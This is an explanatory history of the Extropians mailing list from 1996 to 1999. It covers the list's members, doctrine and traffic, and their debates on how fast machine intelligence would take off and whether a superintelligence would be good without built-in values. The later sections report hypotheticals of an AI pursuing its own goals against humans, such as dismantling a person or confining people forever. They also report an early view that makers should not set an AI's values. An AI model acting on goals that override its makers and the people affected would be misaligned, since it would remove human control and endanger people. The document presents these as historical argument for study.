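# The Extropians mailing list, 1996 to 1999

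## What was the Extropians list, and who took part?

The Extropians list was an email discussion forum that began in 1991. The Extropy Institute, a small non-profit in California, ran it through the rest of the decade. Its subscribers wanted technology to remove the limits on human life, above all ageing and death, but also the limits on intelligence and, for many of them, the limits that governments impose. They wrote about cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later), space travel, gun laws, electronic money and Ayn Rand. Between 1996 and 1999, some of them also argued at length, and somewhat heatedly, about what would happen once machines became more intelligent than people.

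### Extropianism

Extropianism, Max More's philosophy of open-ended improvement of human life through reason and technology, came before the list. More treated it as one brand of transhumanism, the wider view that people should use science to outgrow the human condition. In 1988 More, a British philosopher who had moved to Los Angeles, and a friend who wrote as T.O. Morrow published the first issue of a magazine called *Extropy*. It had a print run of 50 copies, according to *The Extropian Creed* (Goertzel, 2000), a critical portrait by an AI researcher who knew some of the members. The Institute followed in 1992. "Extropy" was a play on entropy, and *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1998) defined it as "the extent of a system's intelligence, information, order, vitality, and capacity for improvement". More acknowledged in a post of 5 March 1999 that nobody could measure this, and what he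 offered was a set of attitudes.

Version 3.0 of the Principles has seven headings: perpetual progress, self-transformation, practical optimism, intelligent technology, open society, self-direction and rational thinking. Practical optimism bears most on arguments about dangerous machines. More used the term for a habit of acting on positive expectations, which he contrasted with both pessimism and faith. He described faith as confidence that some outside force (he listed God, the State and extraterrestrials) would solve our problems for us. This is somewhat at odds with some members' hope that a machine would do so. On risky inventions, he favoured "careful and cautious development of powerful technologies", and in the same sentence promised neither to stifle progress nor to cringe before the unfamiliar. He named no technology that extropians should refuse or delay.

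The list's politics leaned libertarian, more clearly among its members than in its doctrine. In version 2.6, from 1995, More had put the free market at the centre of a principle he called "spontaneous order". In version 3.0 he replaced it with "open society", which rules out authoritarian systems but prescribes no particular economy. Some members took this as a betrayal. More replied in March 1999 that libertarianism is a means to extropian ends, and that not requiring it is different from rejecting it. A year and a half later, Goertzel still thought the vast majority of extropians were radical libertarians who wanted to abolish government or nearly so. He gave no count, but the list's rules fit his impression. The version that Mike C. (1997) posted in *Meta: Remember The Faqs* gave socialised medicine as an example of a cause whose defenders could expect refutation and then silence. Members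 with such views were unlikely to favour regulation as a first response.

Outsiders mostly objected more to the optimism than to the politics. The writer Erik Davis, in a column for the web magazine Feed, described an "almost adolescent hatred of limitations" and accused extropians of ignoring how their changes to human nature would affect culture and psychology. More (2000), in *Full text of my response to Erik Davis from Feedmag*, called the first remark a slur and attributed the second to shallow research. But he admitted that until recently extropians had talked more about the possibilities of new technology than about its dangers, since there was "no shortage of doomsayers to do that job". That seems a fair description of the Principles, but less so of the list, where members had by then spent years arguing about dangers.

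### From a private list to a public archive

The list was closed for its first five years. Subscribers paid, and nobody could forward a post without its writer's permission. Freeman (1996), in *History/archive of list*, wrote that this let people speak with some confidence that their employers would not hear of it, but he doubted that this was the real reason for the policy. He guessed that somebody had once tried to sell the archives on AMIX, an early online market for information, but he could not get anyone to confirm it.

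The public archive dates from July 1996, when David McFadzean announced a web page that anyone could read. On 3 August 1996, More told a subscriber that there was no archive for the first five years. Another member repeated this in 1999, and on 16 June Yudkowsky compared the loss to the burning of the Library of Alexandria. More replied the same day that he had practically everything since 1991 or 1992. So most of the early posts had been kept, though not published. At least one issue of the *Extropians Digest*, from 1993, has since appeared online, and it includes a notice that the list is private.

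After 1996 it was unclear whether the list was open to everyone. In March 1997 anybody could join by sending an email. By November, More (1997), in *Extropy Institute*, was calling it a "members-only list" and counting a subscription among the benefits of membership. The membership fee had risen from $30 to $95 a year, but the instructions for joining the list had not changed. The rules banned insults and set up a small private legal system for quarrels, in which the list administrator acted as judge and an adjudicator heard appeals. On 17 June 1999, More wrote that the list fell short of the "quality and civility" he wanted and raised the possibility of shutting it down while the Institute rethought it. Others were less bothered by the clutter. In December 1996, a member who signed as The Low Willow recalled that the old list had discussed recipes, and that this had been more practical than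 most of its threads.

It is hard to say how many people took part. In June 1997, Bartley Troyan posted to the list an entry from the guide alt.culture that called extropians a "mini-cult of fewer than 500 members". *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0*, a history from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, gives thousands of subscribers to the main list and its regional and topical offshoots. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, an announcement of a searchable copy of the archive, gives the firmest figure of about 130,000 messages by 2,000 authors over roughly eight years.

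### Was 1996 to 1999 the busiest period?

These years were probably not the list's busiest, although people often say they were. The archive software numbered posts as they came in, so the numbers of two dated posts can be used to calculate the average posting rate between them. For instance, *EXTRO-3* (Reynolds, 1997), a conference report of 10 August 1997, is number 13,122, and More's reply to Davis, posted on 21 December 2000, is number 73,622. Posts by Mike Lorrey on 8 December 2001 and More on 3 June 2002 provide later data points.

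| Period | Posts | Posts per day |
|---|---|---|
| 18 Nov 1996 to 10 Aug 1997 | 10,008 | 38 |
| 10 Aug 1997 to 11 Sept 1998 | 14,311 | 36 |
| 11 Sept 1998 to 13 Dec 1999 | 21,600 | 47 |
| 13 Dec 1999 to 12 Mar 2000 | 5,591 | 62 |
| 12 Mar 2000 to 21 Dec 2000 | 18,998 | 67 |
| 21 Dec 2000 to 8 Dec 2001 | 23,496 | 67 |
| 8 Dec 2001 to 3 June 2002 | 10,140 | 57 |

These estimates may be too high. The monthly index *Extropians By Subject* lists 1,633 messages for August 2000, or 53 a day, while the serial numbers imply 67 a day for most of that year. August may have been quiet, or the software may have assigned numbers to posts that never reached the index, and one month of data isn't enough to tell. But even 53 a day is above the average for any period before December 1999, and if the serial numbers overstate the count by the same proportion throughout, the upward trend remains.

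There may also have been an earlier peak. The digest of 17 July 1993 is issue 394 of that year, so about two went out each day. It holds 23 messages, which suggests about 45 messages a day if that issue was typical. Traffic then fell sharply. Wilson (1994), in *Extropians List Statistics 5/23 (fwd)*, forwarded the list's own count of 24 messages over about a week in late spring, or three a day. The list recovered between 1996 and 1999, and those years stand out because they are the first that anyone can read in full.

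### The people

More was the Institute's president throughout. He had received his doctorate from the University of Southern California in 1995 for research on personal identity. On the list, he wrote the doctrine and hosted and refereed the arguments that the others came for.

Eliezer Yudkowsky was a teenager when the public archive opened and turned twenty in 1999. He held no academic post. He wrote long essays on the web about machine intelligence and was designing an AI that would improve itself. He wanted to speed up that project at the time, but later came to see it very differently. His email signature in 1999 included "Voting for Libertarians" and "Heading for Singularity".

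Robin Hanson worked in AI research before retraining as a social scientist. He finished his doctorate at Caltech in 1997, held a fellowship at Berkeley, and joined George Mason University in 1999 to teach economics. *The Tomorrow People* (McClellan, 1995), a cover story on the group in the British newspaper The Observer, called extropians a "boundlessly optimistic Californian cult" and singled Hanson out as chief among the thinkers. His best-known ideas by then were a betting market on disputed scientific and social questions, which he called idea futures, and an analysis of what would happen to wages and populations if people could copy minds into computers.

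Nick Bostrom, a Swede, was a graduate student in philosophy at the London School of Economics. In *Predictions from Philosophy?* (1997), he proposed a new kind of philosophy aimed at prediction. He also commented on drafts of the 1998 Principles, for which More thanked him. In 1996 Bostrom sent the list a racist message, asserting that Black people are less intelligent than white people and using a racial slur. In January 2023 he published an apology repudiating the message. Critics objected that he had not plainly withdrawn the claim about intelligence and had left open whether genes contribute to differences between groups.

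Anders Sandberg, also Swedish, was studying computational neuroscience in Stockholm and was among the list's most even-tempered regulars. When a newcomer questioned the Principles in October 1999, Sandberg welcomed the questioning and said that people who chanted "You are wrong, because the Extropian Principles say so!" would not be rational transhumanists. Hal Finney was a programmer who worked on PGP, the email encryption software. He had written about protecting privacy with electronic cash in Extropy Institute's *Extropy n.2* (1993), and in 2009 he became one of the first users of Bitcoin.

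### The vocabulary

These people shared a private vocabulary, much of it from science fiction. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge used "singularity" for the point at which smarter-than-human minds make the future unpredictable to us. Philosophers have since used the word for a process. Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, uses it for a rapid rise in intelligence as each generation of systems creates a more intelligent one. A slow change might also make the future unpredictable, and so fit Vinge's sense but not Chalmers's. A "superintelligence", which posters shortened to SI, is a mind far better than the best humans in practically every field. A "Power", a term members took from Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*, is a superintelligence with godlike abilities. "Takeoff" is the passage, fast or slow, from roughly human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence.

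Members saw several ways of getting there. One was a "seed AI", a program that repeatedly improves its own design until it exceeds its makers. In Goertzel's account of Yudkowsky's plan, the first step was to write a fairly simple program of moderate intelligence that could change its own code. Another way was "intelligence amplification", or IA, which means making human minds smarter with drugs, surgery, genes or computers. "Uploading" means copying a person's mind from the brain into a computer. "Nanotechnology" had a narrower meaning than it does now. It referred to machines proposed by the engineer Eric Drexler that would build things atom by atom. Such machines could be very useful, but they could also be catastrophic if misused or out of control, so it seemed to matter greatly whether nanotechnology or AI arrived first.

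Bostrom's term "fundamental values" means the goals an agent pursues for their own sake and by which it judges its other goals. His "orthogonality thesis", which he put forward in 2012, is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. People on the list were already arguing in the 1990s about whether this was true, before they had that name for it.

### The conferences

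The Institute also brought members together in person at conferences. The third, Extro 3, took place in San Jose on 9 and 10 August 1997, with Drexler as keynote speaker and 165 people attending. More (1997) sent out the programme beforehand in *EXTRO conference on the future*. It scheduled sessions on the body and the brain for Saturday, including human germline engineering, anti-aging medicine and the future of gender. Sunday's sessions were on computer security, investment, environmentalism and the design of societies in space. One of the thirteen sessions was about the arrival of AI, a panel that included Hanson.

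Sandberg's Saturday talk was about IA, extending human memory and intelligence, rather than about machines. Reynolds, a salesman from England, described techniques to improve recall and thinking, and said Sandberg reminded him of the Swedish chef from The Muppet Show with "a generous helping of computational neuroscience". The Future of Humanity Institute's *Amplifying Cognition* (2015) still listed the talk eighteen years later, when Sandberg was working at the institute in Oxford under Bostrom. Bishop, who had lunch with Drexler and said hello to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, gave the high point as "We meet" in *my EXTRO 3 perspective* (1997).

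More first planned Extro 4 for August 1998, but it took place at Berkeley on 7 and 8 August 1999, under the title Biotech Futures. Extropy Institute's *Extro 4--BIOTECH FUTURES Conference* lists speakers including Calvin Harley of the biotechnology company Geron and Cynthia Kenyon, who had extended the lives of roundworms. More's update on the programme added a lawyer to speak on gene patents. Neither announcement lists a session on AI. Vinge was due to attend, and More had asked him to speak alongside the novelist Greg Bear about the implications of very long lives.

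A conference programme reflects what organisers can fund and sell, so it may understate members' interest in AI. AI takes up a somewhat larger share of the posts, though still a minor one. Of a hundred consecutive messages from autumn 1999 listed in *extropians by date* (1999), thirteen belong to two threads on AI, one about what would motivate an AI and the other about how to stop it from breaking out. Well over a third are about religion and Ayn Rand.

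## How fast did members expect machine intelligence to take off?

Members' estimates ranged from a fraction of a second to centuries. Most who argued about it agreed that machines would eventually outthink humans. They disagreed about whether a mind that redesigns itself would keep getting faster at it, or would run out of easy improvements and slow down.

### "Staring into the Singularity"

On 18 November 1996, Yudkowsky announced his essay "Staring into the Singularity" to the list, along with a companion piece on intelligence amplification, and recommended both to "all humans on the planet Earth" (*Sites*, 1996). The essay was meant to "forcibly drive home the utter incomprehensibility of beings smarter than human". He concluded from this that discussing life after the Singularity was futile and that people should get there as fast as possible. He called getting there quickly the interim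 meaning of life, because smarter minds could work out the real one.

Yudkowsky kept revising the essay until at least *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5* (Yudkowsky, 2001), and later marked it obsolete. Some of the 1996 wording survives in a post of 3 December 1996, where he quoted his definition of smartness. The definition has four parts: what a mind finds obvious, what it finds obvious in retrospect, what it can invent and what it can comprehend. He then imagined a "Perceptual Transcend", a step up after which everything a mind could once have invented is obvious to it. A mind one step above ours would take in all human knowledge at once, as we take in a picture. He thought this "fairly easy to engineer" with enough computing power, and said he had thought of the idea in about thirty seconds.

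Yudkowsky made a separate argument about speed, given here as Hanson copied it into a September 1998 post. It starts from Moore's law, the observation that computer performance doubles every couple of years. If that trend continued, computers would match human brains around 2035, and ten years later humans would contribute a negligible share of the world's thinking. Yudkowsky then supposed that the computers do the research on faster computers. A group of human-equivalent computers spends two years doubling computer speeds. They now think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4 years, at which point computing power is infinite. Yudkowsky called this a pessimistic projection, because it assumes the machines only get faster and never think better.

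This argument depends on three assumptions. Each doubling must take the same two years of thought as the last. The work must consist entirely of thinking, with no waiting for factories or experiments. And computers as powerful as a brain must come with software that can use that power. Chalmers, who traces the argument to a 1985 article by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, thinks software is a bigger bottleneck than hardware. He also points out that physical limits would stop the doublings short of infinity, though possibly far beyond human capacity. He calls the doubling series a "speed explosion" and distinguishes it from an "intelligence explosion", in which each generation of machines designs a more intelligent one. Either could happen without the other, and Yudkowsky mainly hoped for the intelligence explosion.

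### Singularity-worship

Within a fortnight of the announcement, some members were tired of talk about the Singularity. Forste (1996), in *Singularity-worship*, quoted Sandberg's complaint: "I HATE THIS SILLY MEME!" Sandberg said that too many extropians saw the Singularity as inevitable and easy, and that the idea had no more real support than the inevitability of the dictatorship of the proletariat. He wanted anyone with better support to present it in a well-researched paper. Forste agreed, and added that people who used the word could not agree on what it meant or when it would happen. Later that month, Hara Ra remarked that replacing "Powers" with "God" turned the thread into theology.

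In August 1997 Yudkowsky recalled the charge that the concept had "all the earmarks of an idea that can lead to cultishness, and passivity", and credited it to Sandberg, adding "I believe". He may well have misremembered. When he first answered the charge, on 2 December 1996, he quoted it without a name and addressed his critics as "my good Lyle and More". One of those two seems more likely to have written it, though Sandberg clearly had the same worry.

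Yudkowsky's reply was mostly about passivity. He said that people should make transhumans as soon as possible and that the transhumans would handle everything else, and asked, "how do we get from there to inactivity?" His priorities, in order, were practical intelligence enhancement, nanotechnology, faster computers and AI. He put AI last because he doubted that an unenhanced human could design anything so complex.

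Peter McCluskey, another regular, found the idea of a sudden takeoff one of the most powerful motivators, because the more sudden the change, the easier it was to imagine one person deciding how it went. Sandberg guessed that 95% of people would instead be scared to hear that individuals can change the entire future, and would ask their politicians to make sure it never happened. When McCluskey also admitted to being more complacent about cryonics research because of the Singularity, Eugene Leitl replied, "See? The harm's done, already."

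Eight months later, in *Sandberg 1, Yudkowsky 0* (Yudkowsky, 1997), Yudkowsky described a professor who had read "Staring", liked it, and thought of retiring because everything he did would soon be obsolete. The professor worked on more efficient chickens. Yudkowsky suggested that feeding more people would help bring about the Singularity, and the professor decided to stay on. Yudkowsky conceded that the idea could lead to passivity, though not that it was wrong. He said he couldn't really understand how it had that effect, and asked the list for a better way to present it. A guess and one professor's reaction aren't much evidence about how people in general would react, but nobody in the thread had anything better.

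### The panel at Extro 3

A panel at the Institute's conference in August 1997 discussed the disagreement about speed. More had billed it as "AI Onset: Continuity or Singularity?", and Marvin Minsky chaired it. According to Reynolds, Minsky argued that the singularity would happen once a machine could design a better machine with similar properties, faster than humans could. Hanson disagreed, but Reynolds did not record why. Reynolds thought this could hardly be far off, since computers already did much of the work of designing computers.

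Minsky's criterion marks the moment when machines take over the design work. The work might not speed up after that, because the next machine might be correspondingly harder to design. Hanson made this point a year later, and it may have been his objection on the day. Reynolds took the panel's overall message to be "We're not getting anywhere", and he headed that part of his report "AI Researchers Make No Progress (again)".

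### The Vinge discussion of September 1998

Hanson thought conversations about the Singularity wandered too much for anyone to test the idea. As he describes in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied to them. The discussion then moved to the Extropians list, where anyone could join in from 6 to 20 September 1998. Those Hanson invited included Minsky, Drexler, the physicist Freeman Dyson and I.J. Good, the statistician who had proposed the intelligence explosion in 1965. None of these four commented, and the thirteen who did were mostly list regulars and science fiction writers.

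They were commenting on ideas from Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (1993). Vinge described "an opaque wall across the future", past which even the most careful extrapolation failed, and expected the change to be faster than any earlier technical revolution. In *Comments on Vinge's Singularity*, which collects the thirteen contributions, Bostrom complained that this treated several separate claims as one. He argued that progress might become nearly vertical, and machines might become superintelligent, without the result being unpredictable.

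Members criticised the idea of a wall, beyond which the future can't be predicted, more than the predicted speed of takeoff. In *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998), Hal Finney responded to the comparison of humans facing posthumans to insects facing humans by asking what insects know about us. Butterflies avoid large animals, which is correct as far as it goes, since some people try to catch them. Lice and cockroaches have equally crude models of people and do well among them. Finney concluded that we might be like ants beside posthuman minds and still predict the parts of their behaviour that matter to us.

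Hanson objected to another of Vinge's comparisons, that of humans to goldfish. He argued that a goldfish fails to understand people because it can't think abstractly about anything, and we can. Damien Sullivan argued that a Power would differ from us only as a computer with a large memory differs from one with a small memory, whereas a real difference in kind would be more like that between a computer and a wristwatch. Yudkowsky had already answered a version of this in 1996, when he wrote that a human brain could only simulate such thoughts "through billions of years of labor". That is a fair answer if the question is whether anyone could follow a Power's reasoning in practice, but it doesn't address Finney's argument, which needs only rough predictions. Bostrom objected to the wall on more practical grounds, arguing that if nothing about the world beyond it can be known, there's no point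 in trying to make the Singularity go well.

Yudkowsky's invited comment is the most extreme of the thirteen on speed. He described a slow stage, lasting up to a generation, in which the first enhanced minds disrupt society, followed by a stage in which a seed AI rewrites itself. The second stage "can take a fraction of a second", starting from a program far less capable than a human. His T-shirts read "Singularity 2005", which he said was a target date, not a prediction. He guessed it would happen between 2005 and 2030. He had by now reversed his 1996 priorities and thought that going straight to AI would avoid the dangers of the slow stage. He mentioned enhanced humans as a fallback in case ordinary humans couldn't write the program.

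Bostrom also expected a fast takeoff, but he thought its speed depended on which technologies were available. With adequate hardware, he thought methods such as neural networks might produce superintelligence in "as little as a few years". He expected superintelligence to lead quickly to nanotechnology, which would make it easy to build hardware more powerful than a brain. He didn't think nanotechnology alone would produce a singularity, because people would still have to design everything they wanted it to build.

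More was sure that human-level AI would arrive, but he doubted that much would follow immediately. Human cognitive scientists already have human-level intelligence, he pointed out, and they have not used it to make themselves smarter. A very fast mind would still have to run experiments and wait for the results, so large improvements in intelligence might take "years or decades or even centuries". Even a true superintelligence would need money and the cooperation of slower people and companies to change anything, and businesses had used computers for decades before productivity visibly improved. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". Alexander Chislenko, another regular, thought that if we could model a small insect now, a million times more speed and memory would only give us "a lot of very fast insects" unless design methods also improved.

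Sandberg thought it would be very hard for one small group to outpace everyone else, because advanced projects need specialists in many fields, and hiring them makes the group larger. He guessed that the smallest group able to keep developing indefinitely was somewhere between a small nation and the entire world economy. New technology also spreads. In the 1980s Swedes called the mobile phone "yuppie-nalle", the yuppie's teddy bear, and by 1998 a sizeable share of them owned one. But Sandberg said he had assumed little about intelligence amplification, which could greatly speed up growth, so his argument is weakest in the case Yudkowsky had in mind.

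Vinge answered the commenters one by one. He still expected a very fast transition, but told More that a slow one would be much safer and that he hoped for it. He also suggested that the transition might fail if the usefulness of software grows only with the logarithm of the hardware's power, since each doubling of that power would then add only the same amount of usefulness.

### Hanson's economic case

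Hanson's comment began with a story that he thought many people had in mind. An engineer makes itself 1% smarter, uses the gain to do the same again a little sooner, and so reaches infinite intelligence in a finite time. Hanson objected that this works only if the task stays equally hard, and tasks usually get harder because people make the easiest improvements first. Schools teach the most valuable ideas early, so later years add less. Factory workers get faster with practice, but more and more slowly. Average IQ scores had risen a great deal over the century, but the rise had not accelerated. And for decades computers had made engineers more capable without speeding up Moore's law, because "their design tasks got harder."

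Hanson then argued that, in the economy as a whole, faster or smarter thinking makes some kinds of production cheaper. That raises world output once, but growth afterwards need not be any faster than before. He allowed that growth might speed up as the world economy gets larger, but this had been happening for millennia and suggested only that the historical trend would continue.

Hanson added on the list that computers had become enormously faster over the century but the rate of progress hadn't increased much. Finney replied that computers might still be too small a part of the world's total brainpower to make a difference, and that in a few decades they would be most of it. Hanson was willing to suppose so. He said that if computing power kept growing at its current rate and came to dominate the economy, output might double every two years or so, but he wasn't sure this was fast enough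 to count as Vinge's scenario. Hanson was on the cautious side of this argument, yet no large economy has ever grown nearly that fast, and most economists would have thought such a future absurd.

Hanson wanted Vinge to defend a definite claim about speed, and on 16 September Vinge in effect declined. He reduced his position to two claims, that superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued, and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". These claims were milder than the opaque wall, and neither specified a speed. Vinge did rank the possible outcomes by how likely he thought they were. He put a very hard takeoff, growing out of finely distributed computer systems, first. He ranked no Singularity at all second, because people might never learn to manage complex software. Intelligence amplification tied for third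 with "Metaman", a gentle merging of people and machines into one global organism.

"O.K. Uncle," Hanson (1998) replied in *Singularity*. He had assumed that Vinge's concept was specific enough to hold a discussion together. As far as he could now tell, Vinge meant only that big changes would come with superhumans, and wasn't willing to defend his opinions about how fast those changes would come. That seems a little hard on Vinge, who had never promised a theory of growth, but Hanson was right that Vinge had not defended a specific claim about speed.

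### Does the next doubling get harder?

Two days later Hanson turned to "Staring into the Singularity", which he called the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive growth. He took its argument to be that the pace of hardware improvement depends on the amount of thinking available, and he doubted this whether it meant all human thinking or only that of hardware researchers. Humanity had tripled since 1930 without a matching change in the doubling time, and for most of history there was no computer hardware to improve. Nor would anyone expect the doubling time to halve if the number of hardware researchers doubled next year. He found little to discuss about better thinking, as opposed to more or faster thinking, because Yudkowsky had not said how its effects would scale.

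Yudkowsky answered the same day. He said the passage illustrated positive feedback and had never been a technical argument. He agreed that it did not describe a plausible situation, since nothing justified an endless run of doublings. He meant it as a minimum case that left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any improvement in intelligence itself. Once technology can improve the minds that make technology, he wrote, "you are no longer dealing with the _human_ progress curve". He thought that with computing power equal to a human brain and a Manhattan Project, he could build a mind of more than human scientific ability within five years, and that the Singularity would follow "somewhere between one hour and one year later".

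Positive feedback alone isn't enough to show that takeoff would be fast. Suppose, as in the essay, that the machines do all the research and that their speed first doubles after two years. If each doubling needs r times as much work as the one before, it takes r/2 times as long, because the machines are now twice as fast. If r is below 2, all the doublings together take 4/(2 − r) years.

| r | First four doublings, in years | All doublings together |
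|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 | 4 years |
| 1.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.13, 0.84 | 8 years |
| 2 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | never finish |
| 3 | 2, 3, 4.5, 6.75 | never finish |

Every row has positive feedback, since faster machines always do the next piece of research sooner than slower ones would have. But the times shrink only when r is below 2. Yudkowsky's essay takes r to be 1, and Hanson's examples are reasons to think it is higher. If r is exactly 2, machines improve at a steady exponential rate for as long as physics allows. Sullivan recognized this on the list. He wrote that chips already helped to design the next chips and that handing over the rest of the job was the obvious next step, then asked, "But would it be explosive, as opposed to exponential? I don't see why."

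Hanson's evidence from the chip industry doesn't determine r, though. If the doubling time held steady while engineers became more capable, the work needed for each doubling must have grown about as fast as their capability. If better computers had doubled what engineers could do each time, r would be 2. If they had added only a tenth, r would be about 1.1, and machines whose research speed doubled each time would finish each doubling sooner than the last. Hanson asked whether anyone had figures on the number of people in hardware research, but none of the selected posts gives any. Yudkowsky ended his contribution with a mock-biblical history of the debate, in which each man "placed confidence in their own field above all others".

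Hanson and Yudkowsky resumed the argument in a series of blog posts in 2008, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. In one post, *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky guessed that much better computers would cut Intel's doubling time from eighteen months to perhaps seventeen, because a lack of computing power wasn't holding the engineers back. If so, the history of Moore's law is a poor guide to what would happen once machines also did the engineers' thinking.

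If AI sped up research on AI itself, that would be evidence against Hanson's view that harder tasks cancel out the gains from better tools. One such speed-up wouldn't show whether r would stay below 2, since later doublings might still get harder. It also wouldn't refute More, who based much of his argument on the slower pace of companies and institutions.

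## Did they think a superintelligence would be good without being made so?

A fast takeoff would leave people little time to correct a machine with the wrong aims. Yudkowsky thought that a sufficiently intelligent mind would probably work out what is right and do it, and that its makers should not pick its values. Bostrom thought that its makers had to pick them. They and several other members argued about this on the list from December 1998 to March 1999.

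Yudkowsky did not use "right" to mean kind to humans. He allowed that the right thing might turn out to be getting rid of us, and he was willing to leave that decision to a superintelligence.

### The argument from unknown values

Yudkowsky distrusted the goals people are born with. On 2 December 1998 he told another member, Paul Hughes, that putting survival first meant "embracing a set of genetic puppet strings". Human desires evolved among hunter-gatherers, and he saw no reason to expect them to match what is really worth doing. He wanted a goal that followed from logic alone.

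He argued, roughly, that either some goals are objectively worth pursuing or none are. If none are, nothing anyone does matters, so no choice can be a mistake. If some are, our choices matter, but we don't know which goals they are. He concluded that we lose nothing by acting as if such goals exist, and that the best thing to do now is to build a mind intelligent enough to discover them. "Staring into the Singularity" had already recommended hurrying on similar grounds.

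On 11 January 1999 Yudkowsky set out his premises as the three rules of a philosophy he called Externalism. The first was that morality is real and independent of observers, so "what should I do now" is the same kind of question as "what is the mass of this particle". The second was that nobody knows what the objective morality is. The third was that it is probably as strange as quantum physics, since our instincts have no influence on it. He was less sure of the first rule than this suggests, but his argument needed only the possibility that it was true. When Hal Finney asked in December whether an objective morality really existed, Yudkowsky replied that the only honest answer was "I don't know".

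On 24 February Yudkowsky restated it as the reasoning of an AI that starts with no goals at all. In ordinary notation, let p be the probability that some goals have value, and let V(A) be what action A would be worth if they do. If no goals have value, A is worth nothing, so its expected value is

p × V(A) + (1 − p) × 0 = p × V(A).

The difference between two actions A and B is then p × (V(A) − V(B)). As long as p is above zero, its size doesn't affect which action ranks higher, so the AI can act as if values exist without believing that they do. This step is valid, but V(A) and V(B) are still unknown, and the argument supports building a superintelligence only if building one has a higher V than not building one.

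### Bostrom's three replies

On 4 December Bostrom rejected the premise that nobody knows what is right. He wrote that probably everyone on the list knew it is wrong to torture innocent people for a small amount of fun, and that together they could come up with many more such truths. He suggested that one might be that people now alive should get the chance to survive the Singularity. He felt pretty sure that it would be right to postpone the Singularity by a year if doing so would greatly improve everyone's chances.

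Yudkowsky answered three hours later. He admitted that if the premise was wrong, "it takes my argument with it". But he would not say that he knew torture was wrong, only that it was "with at least 90% probability, not right", though he added that he would cheerfully shoot the torturer. As for the year's delay, he did not morally care when the Singularity came, provided it came in the next thousand years or so. He was in a hurry because humanity might destroy itself first. He did not object to waiting in principle and disputed only whether a real delay would help.

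Bostrom then pointed out that knowledge needn't mean certainty, and that his argument worked just as well with probabilities. Yudkowsky replied on 6 December, "I think we're basically in agreement here," but he seems to have conceded more than he noticed. If torture is 90% likely not to be right, then killing everyone is presumably at least as likely to be wrong, and anyone who weighs expected values has to count that against a careless Singularity. Bostrom's reply succeeds against the claim that we should bring about the Singularity no matter how much it harms people.

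It doesn't refute Yudkowsky's distrust of instinct. Bostrom had said that human morality might be an arbitrary product of evolution and still be real, as the laws of physics are. Yudkowsky parodied the passage as a defence of the flat earth, set 500 years ago. The parody shows that an opinion everyone shares can be false. But people corrected their picture of the earth by making more observations, and Yudkowsky could not say what the equivalent would be for morality, so he left that question to the superintelligence too.

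In his second reply, on 25 February, Bostrom supposed for the sake of argument that we know absolutely nothing about objective values. In that case, he wrote, searching for them might itself have "horribly negative utility". The argument would then give no more reason to search for them than to do the opposite.

This is right about total ignorance, but Yudkowsky did not think we were totally ignorant. Two days earlier he had written that the "probabilistic landscape" was not flat, because joy was more likely to be good than pain, and higher intelligence was more likely to lead to the best future. Those guesses let him recommend building a superintelligence, but his argument also requires that we know too little about morality to put conditions on the search. Bostrom's first reply therefore applies again, because someone who can guess that joy is better than pain can also guess that it would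 be bad to kill everyone.

He could answer that we know something about how to find answers but very little about what they are. An astronomer can know that a bigger telescope will help without knowing what it will show. Similarly, we might have good reason to trust a better mind's conclusions over our own, even about what it must not do. The weakness of the comparison is that a telescope, unlike such a mind, doesn't act on what it shows.

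In the same post Bostrom argued that people are rational if they maximise expected utility by their present preferences. Someone with no wish to discover objective values would therefore be irrational to spend a lifetime looking for them, and might rationally spend it playing the computer game Duke Nukem. This is the weakest of his replies, since Yudkowsky thought that preferences could be mistaken in the way beliefs can, and Bostrom gave no argument against that. But it does show that the case for searching will persuade only people who already care about doing what is objectively right, and the same might be true of machines.

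Another member, Fabulich (1999), found a gap that Bostrom had missed. In *Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, he objected on 24 March that values might be real but relative to the person who holds them, in which case they would not drop out of the calculation as zeros do. If an AI broke Fabulich down for spare parts, the result could have positive value for the AI and negative value for him. Both values could be correct, and he should then not help to build the AI. Yudkowsky replied that his design no longer depended on objective morality. The AI would assume only that one option in any choice was "most correct", and Fabulich could add "to the AI" if he liked. This explained how the AI would choose, but did not answer Fabulich's question about why he should support it.

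### Knowing what is good and wanting to do it

Yudkowsky argued on 4 December that if sparing people is the right thing to do, minds beyond the Singularity will see that and spare them, so we needn't impose our own moral guesses. He added that if those minds turned out not to be bound by morality, "we have a REAL problem", but he saw no way to find out except to try it.

Bostrom said he was "not at all certain that being superintelligent implies being moral", in a passage Yudkowsky quoted on 6 December. He noted that some very intelligent humans are very wicked, and didn't see why this should become impossible above some threshold of intelligence. He was willing to grant that a sufficiently intelligent mind could recognise good and bad, but thought its motivation to act on that knowledge would depend on how much weight it gave to morality in its plans. He therefore thought people should build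 in strong moral drives, preferably ones that placed great value on human survival.

Yudkowsky called this "exactly the wrong answer". His design document, "Coding a Transhuman AI", had a Prime Directive: "Never allow arbitrary, illogical, or untruthful goals to enter the AI." The writer Damien Broderick had already asked in September 1998 how any limited mortal could know in advance what another intelligence would consider arbitrary. Yudkowsky replied that giving up the rule for that reason would be suicidal.

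He thought an AI should look for correct answers because it could then correct its makers' errors. An AI with fixed values would build on the errors, and they might grow with its intelligence. In his example, programmers defined "human" too rigidly and told an AI to value human survival. The AI might keep people alive for trillions of years, forbid them to upload or even to relieve their boredom, and leave them "endlessly screaming"; he said he would prefer a quick death.

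On 7 December Bostrom reduced his proposal to two parts. People should define a moral system that places great value on their own survival and on their gradual change into posthumans, and then give the superintelligence a strong desire to live by it. They would not have to foresee every case, because a superintelligence could work out how they had meant the system to apply. He answered the question of what would happen if they got it wrong with "Then possibly we're fucked." But he thought the risk of Yudkowsky's hell was pretty slim, and that safeguards could reduce it, such as a clause letting humans or their descendants democratically overrule the other laws.

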